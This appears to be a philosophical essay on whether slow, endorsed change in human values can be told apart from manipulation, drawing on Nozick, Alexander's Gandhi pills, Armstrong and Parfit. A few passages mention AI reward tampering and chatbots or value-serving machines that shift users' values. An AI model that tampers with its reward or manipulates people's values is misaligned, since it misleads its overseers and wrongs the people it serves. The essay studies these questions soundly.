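# Wireheading and gradual value change: can slow, endorsed change in human values be told apart from manipulation?

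## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of a reward signal, so that a creature pursues the signal instead of the things it used to track. In humans, it would take a wire, a drug or some future device acting on the parts of the brain that make experiences rewarding. In gradual value change, people come to care about new things and stop caring about old ones over years, usually in steps small enough that they accept each one. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked when such change is growth and when it is manipulation, and whether we can tell the two apart by the person's own approval.

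Two imaginary women illustrate the question. At thirty, Ruth and Helen both care about their children, playing the viola and doing honest work. At fifty, both care only about a certain pleasant feeling and would give up everything else to keep it. Ruth changed overnight, when a surgeon put an electrode in her brain without asking her. Helen changed over twenty years, through hundreds of adjustments that she thought over and approved one by one. For example, she left her quartet because evenings at home were more restful, then tried a mild drug that improved those evenings, then cut her working hours to have more of them.

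Someone clearly wronged Ruth, but it is hard to say who, if anyone, wronged Helen. The two stories differ not only in speed but also in the number of approvals, the chances to stop, and whether another person chose the result. Suppose instead that Ruth asked for the electrode, understanding exactly what it would do, and that the company selling Helen's drug planned her whole course when she was thirty, picking each step because it knew she would accept it. Helen may now seem to have the better complaint, although the speeds have not changed.

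### Wireheading and the experience machine

The word "wireheading" has roots in Larry Niven's science fiction of the late 1960s and in experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. *Defining AI wireheading* uses the word for humans to mean artificial stimulation of part of the brain in place of genuine experience. When applied to an AI, it means tampering with the system's own reward signal. For example, a weather-controlling program that earns reward for raising air pressure might find a way to raise the reward without changing the weather.

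Discussions of human wireheading often cite Robert Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*, although this thought experiment is not strictly about wireheading. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she would think and feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two years, and not know while inside that she was in the tank. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life.

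Nozick was arguing against the view that nothing matters except how a life feels from within. If that view were true, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that supplies the best possible feelings. But we do have reason to refuse, so something else must matter. He suggested that we want to do things and not merely experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have built. In 1989 he added that few parents would want their children to have a happy life that rested on deceptions they never detected, with friends who only pretend to admire their work and a spouse who only seems faithful. The argument depends on the premise that we have reason to refuse, and survey answers have since been more divided than he supposed.

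The experience machine gives a person false experiences but doesn't change her values. The novelist in the tank still wants to write a real novel and wrongly believes she is writing one. If somebody drained the tank and showed her the electrodes, she would have a grievance by her own values. Ruth, by contrast, isn't mistaken about anything, since she knows about her electrode and would want to keep it.

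This affects which arguments carry over from one case to the other. An argument that starts from what people now want can give Ruth a reason to refuse the electrode beforehand, but no reason to have it removed afterwards. In his later text, Nozick makes the stronger claim that connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". If he was right, Ruth has lost something that she does not miss. He would also have objected that the tank does not leave a person as she was, since he thought that someone who had floated there for long enough would have no character left, kind or unkind, brave or timid. But that is his view of what life in the tank does to a person, and the set-up itself does not change what she cares about.

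Nozick mentions in passing a device closer to Helen's case, a "transformation machine" that turns us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, so long as we remain ourselves. He thought nobody would use it to become an ideal self and then enter the experience machine, so something must matter besides experience and character. He did not ask what happens if the transformed person consults her new wishes and uses the machine again, repeatedly. Helen's twenty years are roughly a slow version of this process, with a slightly different person choosing each change.

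### Values, and changes in them

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. In *Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, Nora Ammann (2023) uses a box of chocolates to distinguish values from means. Someone who likes chocolates and believes that a yellow box contains some will want the box within reach. If she learns that the box is empty, she will lose interest in it but still like chocolates as much as before.

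Other cases are less clear. Ammann describes Garry, who sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. He may have acquired a new value, or perhaps he only ever wanted pleasure and found that poetry was a good way of getting it. If pleasure is all that people ever want, wireheading doesn't change their values, and the electrode just gives Ruth what she always wanted with less effort than the viola. The experience machine is relevant here because it concerns whether people want to make music or only to have the feeling of making it. If they want to make music, then Ruth did value something that she no longer values.

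A value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake. Ammann distinguishes three kinds. Anna, who eats meat, changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian (replacement). Bob still values courage but comes to value compassion too (development). Clara, who thought honesty meant not saying false things, comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones (refinement). None of the labels quite fits Helen, who mostly stopped caring about things, and Ammann does not claim the list is complete. She adds that a genuine change shows in how the person reasons and acts, and that it could have gone another way, so someone who behaves differently because a gun is pointed at her has not changed her values.

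Someone whose answers change only for an afternoon has not undergone a change in values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a chatbot moved people's reported priorities toward personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, relative to a control group that had no conversation. By the next task, the priorities had moved back toward where they began. The shift in reported priorities was real, but a person's ordering of values normally changes slowly, through long experience. "Value drift" means genuine changes in values that accumulate without anyone choosing their overall direction. Many people who have spent ten years in one profession could give an example.

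### Approval and manipulation

People also have preferences about their own preferences, called second-order preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she did not want it, and a diner may work through a tasting menu hoping to enjoy it one day. Second-order preferences make it possible to approve of a value change. Endorsement is a person's approval, on consideration, of a value or a change in values, and it matters a good deal when she gives it.

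A man about to become a father may expect to care less about his career and welcome the prospect. During the first years he may notice the change and let it continue, and afterwards he may be glad of it. He approves of the change before, during and after it, but these three judgments can conflict, and then it is unclear which should count. *Choosing for changing selves I* asks whether anyone facing a large decision should consult the values she has when she decides or those she will have when the effects arrive.

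Each kind of approval has a weakness. Approval given before the change may rest on a poor idea of what the new life is like. Approval during the change requires noticing it, which people do not always do. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated a chatbot meant to persuade them about as likable and convincing as a neutral one. Approval afterwards is based on the new values, whose origin is in dispute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, lists as one sign that an AI has distorted a user's values that the user adopts its moral framing wholesale and later rejects it. This sign is sensible, but it only identifies people who come to regret the change, so it would clear Ruth, who has no regrets.

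When values change in many steps, endorsement can also be stepwise or start-to-end. In stepwise endorsement, each self along the path approves the next small change. In start-to-end endorsement, the self at the start understands the whole path and approves of where it ends. Helen approved many of the steps on her path, but at thirty she would presumably have been appalled by a description of her life at fifty. If A approves of becoming B, and B approves of becoming C, we still can't infer what A thinks of C.

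Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. As a first approximation, it is influence short of force that people think wrongful because of how it works on a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by argument and might now make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. The entry contrasts these everyday tactics with the "global" manipulation of the free will literature, where someone reprograms most of a person's mind by neural engineering or indoctrination, and notes that few philosophers have explored the connection between the two. Ruth suffered something close to the global kind. The version of Helen with the scheming drug company falls between the two, because each of the company's moves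 could be as ordinary as one of Irving's, though their combined effect is as drastic as surgery.

### The puzzle

Three claims, each of them plausible, now come into conflict.

1. It is permissible to bring about a small change in a person's values if she endorses the change.
2. If every step in a series is permissible, the whole series is permissible.
3. Some sets of values are such that bringing a person to them wrongs her, whatever the route.

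V₀ stands for Helen's values at thirty and Vₙ for her values at fifty, with a small endorsed change at each step from Vᵢ to Vᵢ₊₁. Every step is permissible by the claim about small changes, so the whole move from V₀ to Vₙ is permissible by the claim about series. But that move is wrong if Vₙ is one of the forbidden endpoints. Helen's endpoint is mild compared with some in the literature, such as that of a pacifist who takes a series of pills, each of which makes him slightly more willing to kill.

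Someone could reasonably deny that endorsement is enough to make even a small change permissible, since a person can approve a change because someone lied to her about it. But they would have to say what else is required, without ruling out the ordinary ways that friends, teachers and spouses change what we care about. At least one step on Helen's path would also have to fail that requirement, and if she was well informed and free to stop at every step, it is not obvious which one would.

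One could instead deny that a series of permissible steps must itself be permissible. Loans that were each fair and affordable when signed can together ruin a borrower, and perhaps value changes accumulate in the same way. But it is then hard to say where the wrong lies. If a single planner arranged the series, the wrong may lie in the plan. If a hundred people each nudged Helen once, without knowing about the others, this view implies that a wrong occurred that none of them committed.

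If no endpoint is wrong regardless of how it is reached, we can assess only the manner of the change. On this view, if others lead a person, through changes she sincerely approves, to a condition in which she would trade her children for a pleasant sensation, they have not wronged her. She may still have suffered a misfortune. Some will accept this, though I suspect more will accept it for Helen than for the pacifist.

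One could also keep all three claims. They conflict only if a series of small, sincerely endorsed steps can reach a forbidden endpoint. One might hold that a clear-headed person would always refuse at some step, though this is an uncertain assumption about human psychology.

### Process, endpoint and steering

A test meant to separate growth from manipulation has to judge something, and there are three things it might judge.

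A test might judge the process by which values change. Writers on this subject call a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the merit of the resulting values. One natural requirement is course correction, the person's ability to slow, stop or redirect the change while it is under way. Process tests are attractive because people who disagree about what is worth valuing can still apply them. But they can err by allowing illegitimate change or by blocking legitimate change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* describes two matching risks from AI systems, which could cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate change. A rule strict enough to have stopped Helen at the first restful evening might also have stopped Anna from reconsidering meat.

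A test of the endpoint would assess whether the resulting values are good, and would treat Ruth and Helen alike. It needs a standard, but Helen at thirty would condemn the values she is content with at fifty. Any third standard must come from outside both sets of values and be defended separately.

The test might instead look at who or what steers the change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* recounts the story of Sweet Sally, a very gentle person who wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour because psychologists have erased her values in the night and installed those of a killer named Chuck. Chuck had worked to make himself cruel. The two now share the same values but acquired them differently, and one difference is who did the work. Daniel Dennett, in a passage from *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that The Information Philosopher reproduces, considered the idea that only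 manipulation by purposeful agents, for their own ends, excuses a person from responsibility for what she does. He objected that educators are purposeful agents too, and that one of their ends is to turn children into reliable moral agents. Alfred Mele, another philosopher of free will, rejected the principle behind the idea in 2006. Their dispute is about whether the changed person is to blame for what she does next, not whether anyone wronged her, but the difficulty about educators arises for both questions.

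Steering someone's values can be wrong even if some drift would have happened anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about nudges, small influences on choice that work without force. Passengers on a packed subway car are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, everyone's values shift under influences that nobody planned, but that does not entitle the drug company to shift Helen's deliberately.

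The evidence is of very different kinds. Thought experiments can hold the endpoint fixed and vary one feature at a time, but they assume what is hardest to check in real life, such as that an approval was sincere. Philosophical theories propose conditions for a value to be a person's own, and formal models show what follows when a chooser's preferences will change. Experiments and surveys measure whether people notice an influence and whether they later stand by its results. Patients with electrodes in their brains are the closest real counterparts to Ruth. History includes moral changes that hardly anyone would now reverse, as well as people who learned to want only what they could get. The records of recommender systems and chatbots show small influences on very large numbers of people, many of whom never set out to change anything about themselves.

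## Thought experiments in which every step is endorsed

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering the pacifist Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would make him kill them. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would remove 1% of his reluctance to kill. He accepts because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money might save lives if he gave it to charity.

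Gandhi then gets the same offer again and again. Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi, after sober thought, would take five pills and stop, because 95% may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of still acting as a pacifist. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill already cares a little less about pacifism, and he regards a fall to 90% much as the original regarded a fall to 95%. If every Gandhi tolerates a successor up to 5% more murderous than himself, he ends up killing everyone he meets in the streets of Delhi.

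### Twenty tolerated steps

The original Gandhi starts with 100 points of reluctance. By Alexander's rule, a self with c points accepts any successor who has at least c − 5. The self at 100 accepts the self at 95, who accepts the self at 90, and so on until the twentieth move takes him from 5 to 0. By then he has taken 100 pills and earned $100 million. The original Gandhi accepts only the first of these twenty successors.

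Acceptance between neighbouring stages doesn't carry over to the first and last stages because "within five points of" is not a transitive relation. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, Ann is taller than Cat. But if Ann lives next door to Ben and Ben lives next door to Cat, Ann may live two houses from Cat, and on a long enough street a chain of neighbours can link people who live any distance apart. Alexander subtracts points, but the result would be much the same if each pill removed 1% of the remaining reluctance, since Gandhi would still fall below a hundredth of his original reluctance at the 459th pill.

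The slide depends on each self judging the next step from his current level. A Gandhi who refused to go below 95 whatever his current level would stop at 95. There is some evidence that people judge an option by comparing it with the others available. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, cites an experiment in which half of the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one picked the mid-range one. In another group, who could also choose an expensive camera, 72% picked the mid-range one. Volokh thinks laws can work the same way, so that once a country has banned small handguns and the old position has dropped out of the discussion, a ban on all handguns looks like a compromise. Choosing a camera is very different from giving up pacifism, but people do seem to shift their standards somewhat as Gandhi does.

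Alexander states the tolerance only for losses. Suppose it also covers gains, so that each self accepts a successor up to five points more reluctant to kill. A hired killer who starts at 0 could then reach 100 in twenty steps, accepting each one. Most people would call his path moral growth and Gandhi's a corruption, yet both men approve every step. Asking whether the first self would endorse the last doesn't separate the cases either, because the killer at 0 would reject the pacifist he will become as firmly as Gandhi rejects the murderer. To prefer one path to the other, we need a criterion other than approval by earlier selves.

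The Gandhis in the story also consider only the next few pills and ignore what their successors will do. Suppose instead that every self can predict all the later ones, and takes a pill only if the final result lies within his tolerance. Anyone at 5 or below will go on to 0. A self at 6 refuses because 0 is six points away. Selves between 7 and 11 can therefore take pills until they reach 6, while a self at 12 refuses because his next pill would eventually bring him to 6. The same pattern repeats at every multiple of six, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops at 96 without swearing an oath.

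This outcome is much better than murder, but he can reach it only if he knows exactly how tolerant each later self will be, down to zero. A mistake about any one of them can move the stopping points above it. The same foresight would also stop the hired killer at 4, because he would see where his later selves were heading.

Another weakness of the story is that Gandhi approves of a trade, a little pacifism for a lot of money, and might well prefer the money without the pill. Helen, who thought over her changes and approved them, seems to have endorsed them more fully. A test could require that a person welcome the change itself, apart from any payment, and Gandhi would fail it at the first pill.

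### Mahatma Armstrong

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, who works on giving AI systems acceptable goals, published *Mahatma Armstrong*, which describes a series of changes that would be endorsed at every step. Each self changes himself because he wants to be better, not because anyone pays him.

Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2 does, and he makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and more concerned about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he extends equal concern to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 worries that nobody has clearly defined sentience and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that the border between living and non-living things is also unclear (viruses, for example) and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reflects that the right beholder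 could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything. Armstrong 7 is then in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he resolves to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in permanent stasis.

Armstrong claims only that his values could change this way, not that they would. He writes that you might trust the person you want to be to do the right things, but not to want to be the right person, especially after several such steps. He was criticizing coherent extrapolated volition, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

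One commenter answered with a scene in which someone shows the series to a young AI as an example of how things should not go. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one, and what general rule prohibits it. The person admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI agrees and asks for the general rule that determines which methods of making people smarter are safe, which brings the person back to the original problem.

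Other commenters took up the challenge. One chose the last transition, since destroying all life is outright wrong and there seem to be reasons for everything before it. But banning only that transition would leave Armstrong 6 valuing rocks as much as children, and his next conclusion follows fairly naturally from that. Another chose the first, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to get the early steps right without knowing what one was doing. "More altruism" could mean several things, and Armstrong 1 never says which he wants. But this reply rules out too much, since wanting to care more about other people is a very ordinary moral ambition, and few who have it could define their terms.

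The middle of the series looks like a more promising place to find a mistake. Armstrong 4 argues that because the border of sentience is blurred, he should ignore it. A commenter observed that even if there is no exact point at which a mind becomes sentient, a dog can still be more sentient than a lettuce. Somebody else noted that Armstrong's selves use "altruism" both for caring more and for caring about more kinds of thing. If the reason to care about others is that they can enjoy themselves and suffer, the selves' concern should extend only to animals that can. Another objection was that Armstrong 5's decision to value "all worthwhile things" is circular, because it amounts to valuing whatever is valuable, and that a cleverer self should have noticed this.

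I find these criticisms persuasive, but they concern the quality of Armstrong 4's reasoning, and he still sincerely endorses his change. A test that examined his reasons would do better than one that counted his approvals, but it would not help with Gandhi, who makes no comparable mistake. With each pill, Gandhi weighs a very small increase in the danger he poses against a million dollars for charity, and the trade is sensible given what he cares about at that moment.

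### Slopes on which nobody's values change

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a puzzle with a similar structure, in which a person called the self-torturer accepts money for each of a long series of increases in pain. Each increase is too small for him to notice, so each trade looks good to him. By the end he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to the start.

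The self-torturer's preferences never change. He always dislikes pain and likes money, so his first and last selves agree that the journey was a disaster, whereas the last Gandhi is content with what he has become. Asking them afterwards whether they would undo the series would therefore reveal the self-torturer's mistake but not Gandhi's. The two cases also differ logically. Each Gandhi can rank all the options consistently, and the trouble arises only because the rankings belong to different selves. The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but also prefers the first setting to the last. No assignment of numbers to the settings can represent those preferences, because the numbers would have to rise at every step and yet finish lower than they began.

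A reader of Armstrong's later essay *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a less painful version. A person keeps changing his condition through fame, company or drugs, and judges each change an improvement, until he compares his present state directly with the original and finds the present one worse. Helen's story could be like this. If Helen at fifty, shown a vivid record of her life at thirty, would want that life back, then perhaps her values have changed less than they seem to have and she has made a series of bad choices. In the story as told in the first section, however, she would not want it back.

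Alexander's second example falls between the two. He sits down to play a computer game, intending to stop at midnight because he has work the next day. At midnight he cares a great deal about the next ten minutes and much less about any later time, and losing ten minutes of sleep makes little difference, so he plays until 12:10. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing at sunrise. Alexander compares the effect of time and impatience here to that of Gandhi's pill. The comparison holds for the sequence of decisions, but the change in what he wants is temporary, and by morning he presumably agrees again that he should have stopped at midnight.

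### Societies and their laws

A whole society could change its values step by step, as Gandhi does. Suppose it has built machines that reliably give people what they value, and that people can alter what they value through drugs, genetic engineering and very skilful persuasion. At each stage, most citizens approve of the next change on reflection and adopt it. The machines then serve the new values, as their builders intended. After enough stages, the citizens' values barely overlap with those of the founders, who would have accepted some early changes but rejected all the later ones.

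In the social version, unlike the pills, the machines that follow the citizens' values also influence those values, through the advice they give and the options they make easy. Some values might be much easier than others for a machine asked to satisfy people to satisfy. Forbidding the machine to influence anyone is hard to make sense of, since living with such machines will change people whatever the machines do. Freezing the founders' values would avoid the drift, but it would make every later generation live by the opinions of people who knew less about its circumstances.

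Laws already have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later bring about decision B, which you oppose. He argues that such slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time to study each question and had simple, stable preferences, because a measure that was unpopular before A would be just as unpopular after it. He describes several ways real voters differ from this. The closest to Gandhi's pills is the "attitude-altering" slope, where living under A changes people's minds about B.

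His example begins with a United States Supreme Court decision that allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person dialled. About twenty years later, when Congress was considering similar powers over internet use, most people on both sides assumed the earlier decision was correct and argued only about how closely the new powers resembled the old.

People might be making the mistake of treating whatever is legal as right, but Volokh thinks they could also be reasoning sensibly. Someone who knows little about peyote but believes that Congress gets such questions right about 70% of the time can reasonably take its ban as a sign that the drug is dangerous. Similarly, most people have no worked-out theory of police searches, so they adopt the Supreme Court's. Volokh conjectures that such slippery slopes are more likely where few people have strong prior views,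 the question looks complicated, and the public trusts the institution that decided it. Each of these conditions would also make it sensible to learn from the institution, so it is hard to tell from them whether a society is sliding down a slope or learning.

Volokh writes that one side's good "learning" is the other side's bad "desensitization". If a limited market in human organs works well and people then accept a broad one, they may have overcome a prejudice or lost a sound moral aversion. He advises an opponent of the broad market to support the limited one only if she has some reason to doubt her own opposition and is fairly confident that evidence good enough to persuade her fellow citizens would persuade her too. This advice is usable in politics, where an unpersuaded citizen can look at the results and keep objecting. It is harder to follow in Gandhi's position, because by the time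 the results are in, he no longer holds his original view and can't judge them from it.

Volokh also lists a mechanism that needs no change of attitude. People ignore small changes because they are usually harmless, and the neglected changes add up. He quotes Aristotle, who compared this to a fortune eaten away by small expenses and warned against the fallacy that if each part is little, the whole is little. Citizens who slide in this way have not endorsed any of the changes, since they were not paying attention. Requiring them to really consider each step would protect them, but the same requirement would not protect Gandhi.

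### Lines and vetoes

Alexander proposes that Gandhi build a fence at a Schelling point, an arbitrary place that becomes a dividing line because people treat it as one. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doubted his own virtue, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever took a sixth. He would then have earned $5 million and kept 95% of his pacifism.

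This works as long as the threat is credible, but it leaves a man at 95 who wants a sixth pill and can't have it. As Alexander notes, that man would like to use the same device to build a fence at 90. His claim to choose the line looks as good as his earlier self's, except that his earlier self chose first. A round number makes a line easier to enforce, just as midnight is an easier bedtime to keep than 12:10, but that doesn't show the line is in the right place.

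*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) recommends fences against value drift in ordinary life, such as being home for dinner every night or meeting each week with people who share one's commitments. Skipping one dinner does little harm, but the habit of eating together may be very valuable. A commenter objected that such rules protect the position a person used to endorse, not the values behind it. If her values change anyway, the rule only sets her at odds with herself. The essay's author replied that following a rule does strengthen the values it expresses, because people develop virtues by practicing them. The commenter granted that this probably happens but thought the coercion mattered more. Neither offered measurements. A Gandhi at 95 might slowly regain his pacifism by keeping his oath, or he might come to resent the oath.

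Armstrong goes further and wants his initial values to prevail wherever they conflict with his later ones on a large scale. He imagines the objection that his own wishes lead to Armstrong 7's values, and replies that he must change the path now that he knows where it ends. He isn't sure whether to give up the altruism, the tinkering with his own motives, or the wish to learn and grow. He also gives Armstrong 7's values no extra weight for having developed from his own, since torture could make him accept any values. The comparison with torture doesn't fully support his position, because nobody approves of each stage of his own torture, but it does show that values don't gain authority merely by developing from earlier ones.

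In effect, Armstrong gives his first self a permanent veto. On Gandhi's scale, this means no later self may go below 95. But not every first self has values as good as Gandhi's. One commenter was reminded of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasons would next require rights for women. Another pointed out that a committed racist with such a veto would remain a racist forever. A third imagined children who foresee that as adults they will care more about work and less about play, and who therefore treat growing up as a problem that needs a safe solution.

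Defenders of the veto can answer some of this. The eighteenth-century man's objection rests partly on false beliefs about women, and he might withdraw it if he knew better. Much of the change from child to adult is also in means rather than ends. Most people who worry about bank accounts do so to secure things they wanted all along, and a child who understood this might object less. But if the veto applies only after we correct the first self's mistakes, it no longer belongs to the actual first self, and someone has to decide what counts as a correction.

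One suggestion was to have the first self and the last self argue, and to accept the last self's values only if the first self was convinced. Someone asked whether being convinced by hypnosis would count, since the last self might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with slower minds and anything else a waste of time.

A compromise would give the veto to a more recent self. A change goes through only if the self of k steps ago would tolerate the result (for the first k steps, the original self decides). Reluctance can then fall by at most five points in any k consecutive steps, so over a long series it falls by an average of at most 5/k points a step.

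| Veto held by the self k steps back | Greatest average loss per step | Steps from 100 to 0 at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 5 points | 20 |
| k = 5 | 1 point | 100 |
| k = 10 | 0.5 points | 200 |
| k = 50 | 0.1 points | 1,000 |

With 1% pills, k = 5 makes no difference, since Gandhi was already losing only one point per step. Larger values slow him down, but for any fixed k he still reaches zero after about 20k steps. If a step takes a year and k is 20, that is about 400 years, so he would die long before reaching zero. A society could last that long, though, and a person who found a way to take the steps faster could reach zero within a lifetime. The rule slows improvement just as much: the hired killer also needs 20k steps to become a pacifist, and an eighteenth-century opponent of equal rights can delay those rights but not prevent them forever.

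A limit on total distance needs a fixed starting point. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* suggested acting on the values of a self at most two or three steps from the present one. Three steps would take Armstrong 1 as far as equal concern for all sentient creatures. The commenter added that this nearby self could later approve a different number, which would let people grow but would also let the limit drift along with their values. Forbidding later selves to change the number restores the permanent veto in another form.

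Armstrong's *An overall schema* gives a reason to consider the kind of steps a person takes as well as the number. Someone struggling to reconcile two values, such as preserving human cultures and protecting individual freedom, can make life much easier by dropping one of them, and a dropped value rarely comes back. A reader proposed that people should not be allowed to resolve their moral conflicts by simplifying their values. This rule would have stopped Helen somewhere between the viola and the pleasant feeling, regardless of what she approved of at the time. But another reader replied that a man who stops applying one set of moral standards to his own race and another to everybody else has arguably simplified his values too, so the rule would also have stopped him.

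## Whether the speed of a change matters in itself

Giving a recent self a veto slowed Gandhi's slide but did not change where it ended. The delay is worth having only if slowness is good in itself or brings something good with it. Ruth's and Helen's stories differ in too many other ways to settle this, so we need cases that differ only in speed.

### Four people who come to care about strangers

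Four hypothetical people love their families and friends and care very little about anyone else. All four end up caring about strangers abroad nearly as much as about their neighbours, and each gives away a third of their income.

- Maya reads an essay one evening which argues that a child's death matters equally wherever it happens. She looks for a mistake, fails to find one, and wakes up with different priorities.
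- Noah goes into hospital for a minor operation, and a surgeon secretly implants an electrode that gives him the new concern overnight.
- Priya spends six years reading economics and working in clinics abroad, and her concern grows as she learns.
- Owen also takes six years. A fundraiser befriends him, praises each gift a little more than the last, teaches him to distrust friends who ask questions, and never mentions that he planned all this from the start.

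A fast change in values can be innocent, and a slow one can be wrong. Most people would presumably group Maya with Priya and Noah with Owen, although grouping them by speed would put Maya with Noah and Priya with Owen. Maya and Priya responded to reasons, and either would have stopped if she had found that the reasons were bad. The electrode would have worked on Noah whatever was true about strangers, and the fundraiser could have used the same methods to lead Owen to a racehorse syndicate.

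Speed might still matter. Priya's values have survived six years and Maya's only one night, which could be a reason to trust Priya's more. But Priya also has far more evidence than Maya, so we should compare cases that differ only in speed. If the surgeon had set Noah's electrode to strengthen by a tiny amount each day for six years, that would seem no better, and Noah would be less likely to find out. And if Priya could live through all her reading and clinic work in a single night, it is hard to see what she would lose, as long as the thinking really took place.

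The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), also sorts changes by cause. He describes a strict version of the view that a person's survival consists in psychological continuity. On this version, a person's character stays continuous through radical changes if she brought them about deliberately or if they came naturally from ageing or experience, but not if they are unwanted and come from tampering with the brain. These criteria do not include speed. Parfit thought we need not choose between the strict version and looser ones, and the strict version does not fit Owen's case well, since praise and friendship are normal causes.

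### What slowness provides and what it hides

Slow change usually has practical advantages. Priya has time to think and many chances to stop. She has to reconcile her new values with her job, marriage and budget as they develop, whereas Maya may find on Monday that she can't pay her mortgage without living by her old values. Priya's friends can object before the change is complete. The jolt of waking up with different values may be another disadvantage of sudden change, and patients with brain stimulators are best placed to describe it.

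The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's mid-1980s essay *Opting* gives a less obvious reason for small steps. If an experience changes only a few of a person's degrees of belief, there are methods for calculating how the others should change, and the structure of the person's old outlook survives. A transformative decision changes too many beliefs and desires at once, as when an ambiguous drawing flips from one figure to another, and the person can't work out beforehand how things will look afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit therefore thinks it reasonable to break a big decision into small, reversible ones where possible. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him first, and a professor offered a post abroad might teach there for a term and then bring the family for a year.

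Small steps can also go unnoticed. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote in 1977 that growing commitment can lock people into a marriage or career they never definitely decided on. They also reported a study of lawbreakers, many of whom reached a life of crime without ever choosing it. These observations are good evidence that people drift into large commitments, but not of how often they do.

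A person's standard of comparison can also shift, as Gandhi's did, and so can her friends'. Someone who sees Owen every week gets used to him as he changes, while a cousin who returns after six years abroad is appalled by how different he is.

To see whether slowness matters apart from all this, compare two arrangements that people enter knowing the terms. A clinic gives Lena a new set of values in one afternoon. Three months later, it restores her old values for two weeks, during which she keeps her memories of the three months and can consult her friends. The new values return only if she asks for them. Karl joins a community that no one can leave and that will change his values over ten years, too gradually for him to notice. Lena's arrangement looks safer, even though her values change more than three thousand times faster.

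The fortnight with her old values matters a great deal, because if the clinic only asked the new Lena whether she was satisfied, she would probably say yes, for the same reason that Ruth would. Outside the thought experiment, returning to one's old values may be impossible. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that for someone whose core has changed, the idea of going back on the decision may not make sense. She may wish she were her old self, but only idly, as she might wish she were a Rothschild.

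Even with the clinic, the restored self may overrule the new one. A note in *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring like his friends with children. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. If the clinic restored his old tastes, he might remember being happy and still be horrified by how boring he had become.

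If Karl had the same reviews as Lena and the same freedom to leave, his ten years would still have one advantage, because some evidence takes time to arrive. In three months Lena can't learn how her new values hold up when her parents are dying or her children have grown up. But this is a reason to gather enough evidence before making a change permanent, and she could do that by changing in an afternoon and reviewing the change for ten years. These cases don't show that slowness has any further value.

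### Whether a slow path preserves the person

Perhaps a person survives slow change, while sudden change replaces her with somebody else. Parfit's work on personal identity can help examine this idea. Direct psychological connections hold between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections and comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of fifty may have few direct connections with herself at thirty and still be continuous with her, because each day links strongly to the next.

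Suppose Helen loses 0.03% of her remaining direct connections to herself at thirty each day. Almost everything survives from one day to the next, so continuity holds throughout. After twenty years, or 7,300 days, 0.9997⁷³⁰⁰, or about 11%, of the original connections remain. If a surgeon instead destroyed 89% of them overnight, he would break that continuity, and on this account of identity the woman who woke up would be somebody else. Yet in both cases the later woman keeps about 11% of the connections.

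Parfit's test also allows very fast change. If 58% of the connections survive each day, every day passes the test, but only about 11% remain after four days. By this measure, a surgeon would preserve the person by making the changes over four days but not by making them overnight. That is a small difference on which to base the distinction between growth and manipulation.

The electrode might not have broken the chain for Ruth. It changed what she cares about, but she still has her memories, her languages and most of her beliefs, which probably make up well over half her connections. So Helen's continuity over twenty years gives her no clear advantage over Ruth.

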